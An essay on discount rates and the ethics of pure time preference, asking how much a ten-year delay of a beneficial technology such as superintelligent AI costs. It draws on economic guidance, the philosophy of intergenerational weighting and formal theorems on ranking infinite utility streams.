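# Time preference and long delays: how much a ten-year wait for a beneficial technology matters

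## Discount rates and what ten years does to value

Time preference is the habit of giving a benefit less weight because it comes later. Economists express it as a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce a benefit's value for each year it is delayed. Governments use discount rates to judge whether a flood barrier or a vaccination programme is worth its cost, and philosophers have argued for well over a century about which reasons for discounting are sound. Discount rates can also help estimate how much people lose if a beneficial technology arrives ten years late.

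A ten-year wait is harder to evaluate when it makes the technology safer. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology could arrive now with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that permanently forfeits its benefits, or in ten years with a 5% chance. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) analyzes a similar choice for AI far beyond human ability and compares it to heart surgery. A patient can wait for a safer operation, but the disease continues in the meantime, and the years of good health start later. In the example above, launching now secures 90% of the benefit on average, while waiting secures 95% of it a decade later. If the catastrophe does no harm beyond the loss of the benefit, waiting is better only when a ten-year delay removes less than about 5% of the value.

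Calculating how much value a delay removes requires a discount factor. *Discounting for climate change*, the preprint of a survey that Greaves published in 2017, defines the discount factor for a future date as the most goods society should be willing to give up now to get one unit of goods at that date. If society should pay at most £74 today for £100 in ten years, the ten-year factor is 0.74. The discount rate is the proportional rate at which the factor falls over time. If the discount rate is constant at r, the factor after t years is exp(−rt).

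### Four reasons for counting later benefits less

People discount for at least four reasons, and from a bare percentage nobody can tell which of them its author had in mind.

One reason to discount future benefits is pure time preference, which Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, describes as valuing a benefit less simply because of when it comes. Someone with a pure time preference cares less about curing a headache in ten years than an otherwise identical one this year. Economists usually write a society's rate of pure time preference as δ (delta), and models of delay often use ρ (rho).

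Growing wealth is a separate reason to discount future benefits. If people in ten years are richer, an extra £100 will do less for them than it would for people today. Time matters here only as a proxy for economic growth, as Tarsney (2017) puts it in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, so this reason would disappear if growth stopped.

Another reason to discount a delayed benefit is that people may not be alive to enjoy it. The size of that risk depends on whether we count human extinction or individual deaths. Beard and Kaczmarek write in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction in his review of climate change, and based δ, the pure time discount rate, on that risk alone. The yearly risk of individual death is much higher, at about 0.8%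 worldwide in 2021. Over ten years, the risk of extinction adds up to about 1% and the risk of individual death to nearly 8%.

Only background risk belongs in the discount rate. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that when the risk comes from the action under consideration, everything that extinction would destroy should be counted as a cost of that action. The danger of a new technology therefore should not be included in the rate. An author who models deaths separately, as Bostrom does, also has to keep them out of the rate to avoid counting them twice.

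The last reason to discount is that money can earn a return. At 5% a year, £61 grows to about £100 in a decade, so a buyer who could earn 5% elsewhere should not pay more than £61 today for £100 in ten years, however patient she is. Greaves notes that this rate can conflict with one derived from wellbeing, but that the conflict disappears once we specify what the project is being compared with. A project may well be better than spending the money now and still worse than another investment. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *We must discount, but how much?* accepts market rates for short and medium horizons where the same people pay and gain. A delayed technology often doesn't meet that condition. For example, a patient who dies in year four waiting for a delayed cure gets nothing from a fund that matures in year ten.

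### The Ramsey equation

The standard way to combine pure time preference with growing wealth goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who worked out in 1928 how much a nation ought to save. The formula that now has his name is not in the paper itself, but it follows from his approach:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for goods, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and δ is pure time preference, which Ramsey thought ethically indefensible. The symbol η (eta) measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as a person gets richer. If η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much wellbeing from an extra pound, and if η is 2, she gets a quarter as much.

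The terms add because the present value of an extra pound in some future year is the weight given to wellbeing in that year multiplied by the wellbeing the pound buys. The weight shrinks by δ a year, and the wellbeing shrinks by η percent for every 1% of growth, or ηg a year. When two quantities shrink at steady rates, their product shrinks at the sum of the rates.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance for appraising public projects, uses 0.5% for pure time preference and adds 1.0% for catastrophic risk, which the basic Ramsey equation leaves out. With η set at 1.0 and growth at 2.0%, the discount rate is 0.5 + 1.0 + (1.0 × 2.0) = 3.5% a year.

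Growth of 2% a year makes people about 22% richer after ten years, so an extra pound then does about 82% as much good as it does today. Time preference and catastrophic risk together reduce that by another 14%, so a pound of benefit in ten years is worth about 71 pence today.

The first of those two markdowns, the wealth term, applies to a pound but should not apply to a year of healthy life, because people who have become 22% richer do not get less out of being alive. The Treasury accepts this argument and leaves the wealth term out for effects on health and life. It discounts them at 1.5%, so they keep 86% of their value over a decade instead of 71%. The wealth term should also be left out when a benefit is already measured in wellbeing, because the term's purpose is to convert goods into wellbeing.

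In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026), the economists who reviewed the guidance for the Treasury, object to the separate health rate. They would convert health into money, let its price rise as people grow richer, and then discount it like everything else. They say this makes no material difference if the price rises 2% a year, and the arithmetic supports them: with 2% growth and a 3.5% discount rate, a health benefit ten years away keeps 86% of its value, about the same as under the separate rate. The rising price cancels the part of the discount rate that reflects growing wealth. Their objection is to the accounting method, so the reason for exempting lives from that part of the rate still holds.

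The equation has a more serious limit when applied to a technology that might transform or wreck the world. Greaves presents the Ramsey rate as a test for marginal projects, meaning small changes to an assumed path of consumption. A technology that could multiply or end growth changes g itself. Freeman and Groom warn that the Ramsey rule "is not an accounting identity", and for the largest and least marginal projects they want welfare analysed explicitly, without relying heavily on a standard schedule of rates. In practice that means adding up wellbeing year by year under each scenario, discounting only for pure time preference and background risk.

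### One person's impatience and a society's weights

The symbol δ can stand for two rather different attitudes. A woman who would rather have a good year now than a slightly better one in 2036 is choosing between parts of her own life. She may be imprudent, but she bears the loss herself. A government that applies the same percentage to public policy gives some people's wellbeing less weight than other people's. With δ at 0.5%, 100 years of life for patients a decade from now count for as much as 95 for patients today, and many of those future patients will be different people.

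A man of eighty has a strong reason to discount a treatment that arrives in ten years, because he may well be dead by then. A health service that cares equally about whoever is sick does not have this reason, because someone else will need the treatment when it arrives.

Some economists want public policy to reflect private time preferences. Greaves presents their argument as an appeal to democracy: interest rates on credit markets show how much present consumption the public will give up for future consumption, and an elected government should follow the public. But people who borrow and save are mostly deciding about their own lives and their children's, and people not yet born can't take part in these markets. The argument is therefore strongest for delays that fall within the lifetimes of the people who borrow and save, which is partly true of a ten-year delay.

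### What a ten-year delay leaves

Suppose a technology yields a constant benefit of b a year forever once it arrives. At a constant discount rate r, the whole stream is worth b/r if it starts today and exp(−10r) × b/r if it starts in ten years. The fraction of the value that remains after the delay is therefore exp(−10r), which depends only on the discount rate. This also holds for benefits that grow or fade, as long as the delay only shifts the whole stream by ten years.

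| Discount rate per year | Value left after a ten-year delay | Value lost | Years of delay that would halve the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 1% | 693 |
| 1.5% | 86% | 14% | 46 |
| 3% | 74% | 26% | 23 |
| 5% | 61% | 39% | 14 |
| 7% | 50% | 50% | 10 |

(The Treasury compounds once a year instead of continuously, which changes these figures by a fraction of a percentage point at its rates.)

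At a 3% discount rate, a technology delayed by ten years keeps about three quarters of its value, because the early years of its benefits still carry substantial weight. A benefit two hundred years away counts for almost nothing at the same rate.

In the opening example, waiting was better only if the delay reduced the technology's value by less than about 5%, which corresponds to a discount rate of roughly 0.54% a year. At 0.1% one should wait for the safer version, and at 1.5% one should launch, so a difference of about one percentage point can change the decision.

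Impatient people should sometimes prefer to wait. The example assumed that a catastrophe forfeits only the new benefit. If it also kills everyone, it destroys the next few decades of ordinary life, and discounting barely reduces the value of those years. In Bostrom's models, a higher discount rate makes the best launch date later when life after a successful launch is longer but no better than before. If life also becomes sufficiently better, a higher rate can move the date earlier.

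Without discounting, the calculation depends on an end date instead of a rate. If the benefit could run at a steady level from now until an end date H years away, a ten-year delay loses 10/H of the total. That is 10% if H is 100 years and 1% if H is 1,000. The top row of the table also shows 1%, because a small constant discount rate r has about the same effect on a delay as an undiscounted future 1/r years long.

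### Whose future it is

The right H depends on whose welfare counts. On the impersonal view, adding good future lives makes the world better, whoever lives them, so a delay is measured against everything that humanity and its descendants might ever enjoy. On the person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, and the number who come to exist has no value in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized this view in 1973, in a line quoted by Beard and Kaczmarek: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Models of when to launch a technology usually use a narrow form of the person-affecting view that counts only people now alive.

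The two views differ on speed. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that someone who wants the most total wellbeing should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, whereas someone who cares about existing people has to weigh those people's risk of dying in a catastrophe against their risk of dying of old age first. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the second, person-affecting view for the sake of analysis, but he wrote in the online discussion of the paper that he would not argue it is correct.

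How much a ten-year delay matters depends on the discount rate, the time horizon and which people are counted. The Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years, according to *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, and with no discounting a decade is one part in a hundred million of that. For people with forty years left to live, the average that Bostrom used in 2003, a decade is a quarter of the time they have to enjoy the benefit. Discounting their remaining years at 3% a year raises the loss to 37% of the benefit's value.

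## Moral arguments for and against giving later people less weight

Most philosophers who have written about pure time preference reject it. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, is one of the few who defend it, and he lists more than twenty works against it. Economists are more divided. Writers on both sides have mostly had distant generations in mind, such as people who will live with today's nuclear waste or carbon emissions. Some of their arguments are weaker when the gap is only ten years.

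### The case for equal weight

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held in *The Methods of Ethics* that the value of a person's happiness, from a universal point of view, cannot depend on when she lives. A burn in 2036 will hurt as much as one today. He accepted giving later people less weight only because of uncertainty. Our effects on them are harder to predict, and they may never exist.

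Some non-utilitarians also reject pure time preference. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, points out that John Rawls, the last century's best-known critic of utilitarianism, found no grounds for it. The political philosopher Simon Caney, also a non-utilitarian, argues that a person's place in time doesn't make her more deserving or her needs less pressing, so it shouldn't affect what she is owed.

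Several economists went further and treated time preference as a mistake. Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty", which makes people see their own future pleasures on a reduced scale. Ramsey attributed it to "weakness of the imagination" in 1928, and Roy Harrod called it "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion" in 1948. Ramsey may have been less sure, however. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage in which he says that he sees time in perspective, as he does space, and that the eventual cooling of the world has almost no present value for him.

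Psychological experiments have since given Pigou some support. Lloyd cites studies in which people imagined a future pleasure or pain as milder than the same event now. But he doubts that this explains how people choose between two groups of strangers. In his main example, a woman will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can stop only one. Many of the people Lloyd asked would save the smaller town, even assuming that life in the two towns will be much the same. He asked them in conversation rather than in a survey, and their intuition could be wrong even if Pigou's explanation of it fails. Still, their answers suggest that a failure of imagination doesn't fully explain the preference for saving people sooner.

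Another common argument compares time with space. A doctor has no reason to care less about a patient because he lives in Lagos rather than London, and by the same reasoning she has no reason to care less because he lives later. The comparison has some merit, but we can affect people in distant places and they can affect us, whereas nobody in 2036 can help a person who dies in 2030. Some defenders of time preference base their arguments on that difference.

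### Who is alive at both dates

Anyone alive in ten years who isn't alive today will be under ten years old, so it is easy to estimate how much the population then will overlap with today's.

About 86% of the people who will be alive in ten years are alive now. The United Nations' 2024 estimates give a world population of about 8.2 billion and roughly 130 million births a year, or 1.3 billion over a decade. At the yearly mortality of about 0.8% that Beard and Kaczmarek cite, around 680 million people will die in that time, perhaps 50 million of them children born during the decade. That leaves about 7.6 billion of today's people and 1.25 billion newcomers. These figures are rounded, and an ageing population will raise the number of deaths a little, but the share should stay close to 85%.

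Almost no one alive today will still be alive in a century. For most purposes, then, a hundred-year delay shifts benefits and burdens between people who never meet, whereas a ten-year delay shifts them among people alive at the same time.

The overlap between people alive today and those who would benefit later also depends on the technology. Nearly everyone who will have dementia in 2036 is already alive, so delaying a dementia drug affects existing people almost entirely. But every child who would receive a newborn vaccine in 2036 has yet to be born.

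### Six defences of discounting

Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, criticised discounting future costs and benefits at a constant yearly rate. He was thinking about energy policy, and his essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives accidental deaths from escaped radiation as an example of a harm one generation might impose on another. He restated the case in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and again with the economist Tyler Cowen in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992).

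Parfit and Cowen give much the same reply to six defences of giving later people less weight. Each defence is based on something that often goes with a later date, such as uncertainty or wealth. They argue that if this factor is what matters, we should discount for it directly rather than for the date.

**Democratic preference.** If most voters care less about the future, perhaps their government should too. Cowen and Parfit reply that whether officials may overrule voters is a separate question from whether the voters are right. Knowing that other voters discount the future doesn't help a voter decide how much it matters. This reply is sound, but officials still have a reason to follow public opinion, at least for delays within the voters' own lifetimes. Even then, a policy that reflects the majority's impatience can harm a minority.

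One argument for giving later people less weight is that effects further in the future are often less likely to happen. But two equally distant effects can differ greatly in likelihood, so Parfit argues that we should multiply each by its own probability. We can predict, for example, that radioactive waste will still be dangerous in 500 years, but not who will govern France then.

There is still a case for a general rate. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, argues that it is rational to discount for outcomes outside the planner's model. For example, an asteroid strike would wipe out the benefits of a new railway, but railway forecasts don't include asteroid strikes. Mintz-Woo finds that such rates tend to be lower than those economists infer from behaviour. A rate as low as Stern's 0.1% would make little difference over ten years. The larger uncertainty in a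 planned delay is usually specific to the plan, such as the risk that a ten-year pause lasts twenty. That risk belongs in the estimate for that plan and is no reason to discount other benefits due in 2036.

The opportunity cost argument for discounting is that money in hand can earn a return. Parfit accepts this as a reason to discount resources that people actually reinvest, but people can't reinvest an afternoon in the countryside or a year free of pain. He also notes that we can set aside less money now to compensate for a harm if it comes later, but this helps the victims only if someone sets the money aside and money can compensate for the harm.

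The same condition applies to a ten-year delay. A health service that postpones buying a treatment and earns 3% a year on the money can buy about a third more of it after a decade, if the price hasn't changed. Its accountants should count those extra treatments as a benefit of waiting. If they then discount the patients' lives at 3%, they cancel that gain, and the decision depends on a discount that doesn't correspond to anything the patients experience.

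**Richer successors.** This defence gives less weight to benefits for later people because they will be richer, which is the wealth term in the Ramsey equation. Parfit objects that some future people will be no richer than we are, and that it is wrong to discount their interests just because their contemporaries are richer. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries can help them with less sacrifice than we can. Wealthy Victorians would have had to sacrifice a lot to help today's poor, while a present-day billionaire could give the same help and hardly notice.

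The argument that later people will be richer is relevant to who ought to pay, but it doesn't make a poor person's suffering matter less. Over ten years, most of those later people are also people alive today, and many of us will be no richer. Growing wealth is still a sound reason to discount money, except for people who stay poor, but it isn't a reason to discount years of life.

One argument for giving later people less weight is that equal weight would demand too much sacrifice from the present generation. The best-known version comes from Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel-winning economist. In his example, only the present generation can make a certain investment, and each unit it gives up produces a small benefit for every later generation, for ever. If all generations count equally, these benefits add up to more than any finite loss, so however much the present generation has given up, it ought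 to give up more. On certain assumptions, Arrow found that equal weight would require saving at least two thirds of income, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He concluded that people are not morally required to sacrifice this much and may give some extra weight to themselves.

The philosopher Joseph Heath makes a similar argument in a 2017 article defending positive time preference. If giving later people equal weight leads to demands that hardly anyone accepts, he thinks we should doubt the principle as well as our reaction to it. The demands also go beyond saving. Southan (2022), in *Summary: Moral demands and the far future*, a digest of another paper by Mogensen, reports that under utilitarianism, improving the long-term future seems to take priority over helping people now in extreme poverty.

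Parfit answers that if we think no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, we should state that limit directly instead of using a discount rate. A discount rate lowers our concern for later people even when helping them requires almost no sacrifice, and it may still require a great deal of sacrifice when the benefits come soon. This seems right. Arrow's argument is a strong objection to unlimited duties, but it supports a limit on sacrifice rather than a yearly discount rate.

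A limit on how much sacrifice can be asked of people could still matter for a delayed technology. If waiting makes the technology safer for everyone who will ever live, the total later benefit may be enormous, but the delay harms people who are sick today. They could reasonably say that others may ask only so much of them, whether the wait is ten years or thirty. An official who decides on the wait, however, gives up nothing of her own, so a permission to favour oneself doesn't help her decide which patients to put first.

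**Special ties.** The sixth defence appeals to the relationships we have with some people and not others. Parfit gave it less than a page, but it has turned out to be the most fruitful of the six.

### Kinship between generations

Mogensen argues that Caney's case for equal weight overlooks agent-relative reasons, which in this case are reasons a person has because of their relationship to someone. For example, Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that she has a higher moral status or that everybody should put her first. Similarly, in his view, later people can have the same moral status as we do while we have stronger reasons to care about those closer to us.

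The economists Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn raised this possibility in a 2007 paper on Stern's review of climate change. Stern later called it the only ethical argument for a positive δ that had "some traction". Mogensen develops it as "discounting for kinship". Under common-sense morality, parents may favour their children strongly, their grandchildren somewhat less, and more distant descendants less still. If each generation may count for less than the one before, the resulting pattern resembles a positive rate of time preference.

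One of Parfit's two objections was that special ties make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, because most people think that a father has a much stronger reason not to send a runaway trolley towards his own child than towards a stranger. Mogensen adds that energy and climate decisions affect who meets whom and so who gets born, which makes it hard to say that such decisions harm the particular people who later exist.

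Parfit also argues that we owe some concern to living strangers and shouldn't care less about our own descendants than about them. Our extra concern for kin can shrink to nothing, but the ordinary concern remains. A constant discount rate eventually pushes the weight on descendants below what we owe strangers. Mogensen accepts this and calculates that a constant 1.5% annual rate would give someone 500 years from now a weight of 1/1,710. To justify this by kinship, we would have to care as much about one of our own as about 1,710 living strangers, which strikes him as excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

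Another problem is that each person's descendants are strangers to most other people. A Dane, for example, may be equally unrelated to poor people in Mali today and to poor people there in 2080. Mogensen responds by treating humanity as a group with ties of its own. He imagines two parents who can save two of three drowning people, but only by acting together. Each parent has one child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Neither parent alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, the present generation as a whole may have most reason to care about the next one, which is made up of its children. The whole argument depends on such shared reasons, but Mogensen leaves open how they arise.

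Even if the kinship argument succeeds, it gives almost no support for discounting across ten years. Eighty-six percent of the people alive then are already here, and their family ties to us will be about as close as they are now. The other 14% will be born during the decade, and under this argument they are closer to us than any other future people. Even giving those children half weight would lower the population's average weight by only 7% over the decade, or about 0.7% a year. Mogensen himself says that people may give their descendants less weight than themselves but don't have to, and many parents give their children more.

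He considers one other tie, living through the same historical moment, but thinks it is too weak to matter much. It wouldn't justify giving people in 2036 less weight than people in 2026 anyway, because most people alive in 2026 will still be alive in 2036.

### Nearness in time as a tie of its own

Lloyd, by contrast, holds that closeness in time itself always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. He doesn't use time as a stand-in for family or wealth. He measures closeness by the time between a decision and its effect on someone, so his view applies even within a single generation. On his view, we would have a stronger duty to save a woman who will otherwise die this year than a woman of the same age who will otherwise die in 2036, even though both are alive now.

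Lloyd explains why nearness should matter by describing what he calls a region of moral concern, which is everything a person can still affect, given that nothing travels backwards in time or faster than light. The woman in the bunker and the people of the nearer town can all influence events over nearly all of the next seventy years. The people the later missile threatens will make their choices after those events have passed. Lloyd thinks that sharing a field of responsibility is a relationship, a little like friendship or common citizenship, and that it can strengthen duties.

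Beard and Kaczmarek are not convinced. They imagine that members of the present generation might have owned slaves, and would then all have a duty of reparation that later people couldn't share. It would be absurd, they say, for people to owe one another extra consideration because they might have been partners in crime. The example is far-fetched, but it points to a real weakness in Lloyd's argument. The people Lloyd describes share only what they could have affected, and people can share that without having anything else in common.

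Oddly, the argument also doesn't apply to newborns. They have no moral duties and so no region of moral concern, and Lloyd accepts that nearness can't strengthen our duties to anyone who lacks moral agency. The discount would therefore apply to a delay in a treatment for adults but not to the same delay in a treatment for newborns.

Lloyd doesn't define how much two regions overlap, so his theory doesn't specify how much to discount lives a decade away, but the bunker example gives a rough figure. Someone who would save 5,000 people now over 6,000 in seventy years must discount the later lives by at least a sixth. Spread evenly, this is about 0.26% a year, or 2.6% over ten years. A person could share this preference for saving the 5,000 and still accept a ten-year wait for a modest gain in safety.

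Lloyd himself discusses a ten-year wait. A patented drug saves lives but is expensive, and in ten years the patent will expire and the price will drop. A health service with a fixed budget would save more people in total by waiting. The philosopher James Wilson calculated that pure time preference would typically need to be at least 3% a year to justify buying the drug now. He thought this was implausible, because at 3% a benefit in 100 years is worth less than 5% of one today. Lloyd answers that the rate could be 3% for the first decade and fall later. That removes Wilson's objection about the distant future, but it doesn't show that 3% is right for the near future. At that rate, saving 100 people today counts as much as saving 134 people in ten years, a much steeper discount than the bunker example requires.

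Beard and Kaczmarek prefer to start from the fact that people can help those who come after them but not those who came before. In one of their examples, a mining accident leaves injured miners in two shafts, A and B. A narrow tunnel lets people move from A to B but not back. Every injured miner matters equally, but only people in A can help those in A, while people in either shaft can help those in B. They conclude that the uninjured miners in A should give priority to the injured beside them. Likewise, only people alive now can help those who need help now, whereas people in 2036 can also get help from others alive then.

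This is a good reason to do first what only we can do. It is weaker if later people will get no help, and Beard and Kaczmarek admit that they have no answer yet for cases where we know this in advance. Its effect on a delay depends on whether later people could repair the damage from a hasty launch. If people in 2036 could repair it, we should put more weight on today's patients. If a bad launch in 2026 would leave nobody able to repair it, today's people are the only ones who can help with either problem, and the argument is no reason to put the sick first.

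### Discounting within one life

Most people alive at the start of a ten-year wait will also be alive at its end, so the moral question is partly whether someone may discount her own future. Greene defends the view that she may not in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*. On that view, rationality requires a discount rate of zero, so it is a mistake to prefer a smaller pleasure now to a larger, equally likely one in ten years.

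The opposite case appears in *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog that Cowen co-writes. The post distinguishes how good an experience feels from what a person wants. Putting off the dentist doesn't make the pain less real when it comes, which favours a zero discount rate for experiences. But a basketball fan may want the Knicks to win a title in 2022 and care much less about a title in 2030. That preference may be irrational, but if satisfying preferences is part of what makes a life go well, satisfying it still has some value.

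On this view, a patient who wants a treatment soon, and knowingly accepts more risk to get it, has a claim to it that nobody could make on behalf of people living a century from now. Her claim covers only the risk she takes on herself, so if an early launch endangers others, her impatience doesn't determine how much risk they should bear.

Most of us care more about our near future than our distant future, and morality permits us to favour ourselves over strangers, but only up to a point. As a result, our own interests far enough in the future count for less with us than a stranger's interests do today. Sung (2025) argues in *Time Bias and Altruism* that we are then morally required to put the stranger first, which creates pressure to give away money we would have saved for old age.

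That point may be far off. If a woman is allowed to count her own present interests ten times as heavily as a stranger's, and she discounts her future at 3% a year, the two weights become equal after about 77 years. After ten years her own interests still count more than seven times as much. If she is allowed to give her own interests only 30% more weight, the two become equal in under nine years. In that case, a healthy forty-year-old who wants a technology held back so that it is safer when she is fifty should give way to strangers who need it now. So Sung's argument matters for a ten-year wait only if we are fairly impatient or the limit on favouring ourselves is strict.

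### A constant rate or a single step

Economists usually discount by the same percentage every year, but few of these arguments support a constant rate. A steady risk of extinction does support one, because each year removes the same fraction of the chance that anyone is left to benefit. A steady return on investments also supports one, but only for money. Beard and Kaczmarek would also use the long-term interest rate to test when it is fair to ask present people to sacrifice for later ones. At 3%, £100 given up today would have to bring at least £134 of benefit in ten years. They call the interest rate a collective judgement about the use of time, but it also reflects expected growth and individual impatience, so it is a doubtful measure of fairness.

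Pure time preference at a constant rate has consequences that even most of its defenders reject. Lloyd points out that it makes saving one person today more important than saving a billion people far enough in the future, which at 1.5% a year means about 1,400 years from now. He therefore wants the weight given to later people to level off above zero, and Mogensen's kinship discount has a similar floor.

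Such a discount also creates a problem that economists call time inconsistency. Suppose a government gives full weight to people it can save now and 80% to anyone it can save ten or more years ahead. In 2026 it compares launching a technology in 2046, which would save 100 people, with a safer launch in 2056, which would save 110. Both groups get 80% weight, so it plans to wait. But in 2046, 100 people at full weight count for more than 110 at 80%, so it launches then. The philosopher John Broome considers it irrational to reverse a policy in this way. Mogensen replies that a society isn't one continuous agent, and that later generations have loyalties of their own. This reply is less persuasive over ten years, because most of the citizens are the same people.

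On the view that only existing people count, a person has no weight before she comes into existence and full weight afterwards. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a milder version from the economist Partha Dasgupta. In one example, we can either save a dying man, who will then have fifty happy years, or let him die and create someone else who will have fifty equally happy years. Many people think we should save the man, because he loses something if we don't, while someone who never exists loses nothing. This reason depends on whether a person exists, so it doesn't justify discounting what happens to her later in life.

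Even the strict version of the step, which counts only people alive today, excludes only 14% of the people who will be alive in ten years. Over that decade, it reduces the population's total weight about as much as a discount rate of 1.5% a year. After a century, a 1.5% rate would still give people about 23% of full weight, while the strict version would give almost everyone alive in 2126 no weight.

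## Formal results on treating all dates equally

Giving every year equal weight is simple if the future ends on a known date. We add up the wellbeing in each year and choose the option with the largest total. If the future never ends, the totals may be infinite. A technology that yields one unit of benefit a year for ever has an infinite total whether it arrives in 2026 or 2036, so comparing totals doesn't show what we lose by waiting. Economists have worked on better ways to rank endless streams of wellbeing since 1960, but every ranking they have found that treats dates equally lacks some other desirable property.

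### How impatience follows from simple conditions

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) proved that anyone who ranks endless programmes of consumption according to a few conditions must be impatient, at least about broad classes of programmes. None of the conditions explicitly includes a preference for earlier benefits. Continuity means that a small change to a programme changes its value only slightly. Sensitivity means that changing consumption in the first year can change a programme's value. Stationarity means that if programmes share the same first year, deleting that year and moving everything else one year earlier leaves their ranking the same. Koopmans also assumed that the ranking of later years doesn't depend on what came before them, and that there is a best and a worst programme.

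Suppose a programme's value is a sum over years, on a scale where the worst programme is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. If a good year added 0.01 whenever it came, a programme with 101 good years would be worth 1.01, more than the best one. Good years that come late enough must therefore add less.

Koopmans's work also led to a formal basis for the usual sum discounted at a constant rate. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, objects that this rule amounts to what the economist Graciela Chichilnisky calls a "dictatorship of the present". If the rule ranks one stream above another, there is always a date after which no change to either stream could reverse the ranking.

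Koopmans was "quite uncomfortable" with his result, according to the economist Tapan Mitra, whom Debraj Ray quotes in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*. The proof doesn't show that impatience is right, because someone who finds impatience unfair to later generations can reject one of the proof's conditions.

### Equal treatment against improvement

Here are two streams, in which each number is the wellbeing in one year and the pattern continues for ever:

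A: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

B: 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

B is A with everything happening two years later. A is better in the first year and the same in every other year, so A should be better overall. This follows from what economists call the Pareto principle, which says that a change is an improvement if it makes some year better and no year worse.

But B is also A in a different order. Both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can pair A's first good year with B's first good year, its second with B's second, and so on, and do the same for the bad years. Every year then has exactly one partner with the same wellbeing. If dates don't matter, neither does the order, so A and B are equally good, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

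Most theorists respond by weakening equal treatment. They require a ranking to ignore the order of years only when we rearrange finitely many of them, for example by swapping 2026 with 2036. No finite number of swaps turns A into B, so this conflict disappears.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied which conditions force a ranking to be impatient. He showed that no complete ranking can satisfy the weaker kind of equal treatment, the Pareto principle and continuity together. A complete ranking compares every pair of streams, allowing ties. Continuity here means that if streams no better than some stream C can come as close as we like to another stream, in every year at once, then that other stream is also no better than C.

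A short argument shows the problem. Let C be a stream that contains every fraction from 0 up to, but not including, 1, with the 0 in its first year. Let D be the same stream with a 1 in the first year, which makes D better. Now rearrange the ten years of C that have the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Move the 0.9 to the first year, the 0.8 to the year that had 0.9, and so on, until the year that had 0.1 gets the 0. The new stream is exactly as good as C, because only the order has changed, but it is within 0.1 of D in every year. Using a hundred years and steps of 0.01 brings it within 0.01 of D, and smaller steps bring it as close to D as we like, so D can't be better than C.

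In 2003, Mitra and Kaushik Basu dropped continuity, asking only for a formula that gives better streams higher numbers, and proved that no such formula exists either. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had shown in 1980 that complete rankings do exist if we require neither continuity nor a formula. He started with the comparisons that follow from swaps and the Pareto principle alone, then used a theorem that extends any partial ranking of this kind to a complete one. That theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many selections without a rule for making them, so Svensson proved that a ranking exists but did not construct one.

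*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) proved that no complete ranking of infinite utility streams that treats all dates equally and respects the Pareto principle can be "explicitly described", and that the axioms behind almost all formal economics don't settle whether such a ranking exists. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2010) used different mathematics to reach the similar conclusion that any explicit ranking with these two properties leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

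In a correction to Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen proved that at least one such ranking places one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame had claimed that such rankings almost never do so. Zame's other theorems still hold, and the new ranking also depends on the axiom of choice, so a planner still couldn't use it.

### Ways out and what they give up

One response is to accept a ranking that leaves some pairs of streams unranked. The overtaking criterion ranks one stream above another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead by at least some fixed margin. If a technology yields one unit of value a year, launching it now rather than in ten years gives a permanent lead of ten units, so the earlier launch is better. But if waiting raises the yield by 1% in every year after launch, the later launch catches up 1,010 years from now and then stays ahead.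 Under this criterion, any permanent improvement, however small, justifies any finite wait.

The criterion can't rank some simple pairs of streams. If we compare stream A with the same stream delayed by one year, the lead alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Gaps like this may not matter much in practice. In one model of economic growth, Koopmans found that every path he couldn't rank was infinitely worse than every path he could, so he could still identify the best one.

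Zame describes two related criteria. One compares long-run averages, so a delay of ten years, or even a million, counts as no loss, but this criterion violates the Pareto principle. Under the other, one option is better than another if it is better at every sufficiently low positive discount rate. The 1% improvement justifies a ten-year wait at any rate below about 0.1% a year, so it also justifies the wait under this criterion. Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024), in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, survey other approaches, including number systems with infinitely large numbers and rules that focus on the worst-off.

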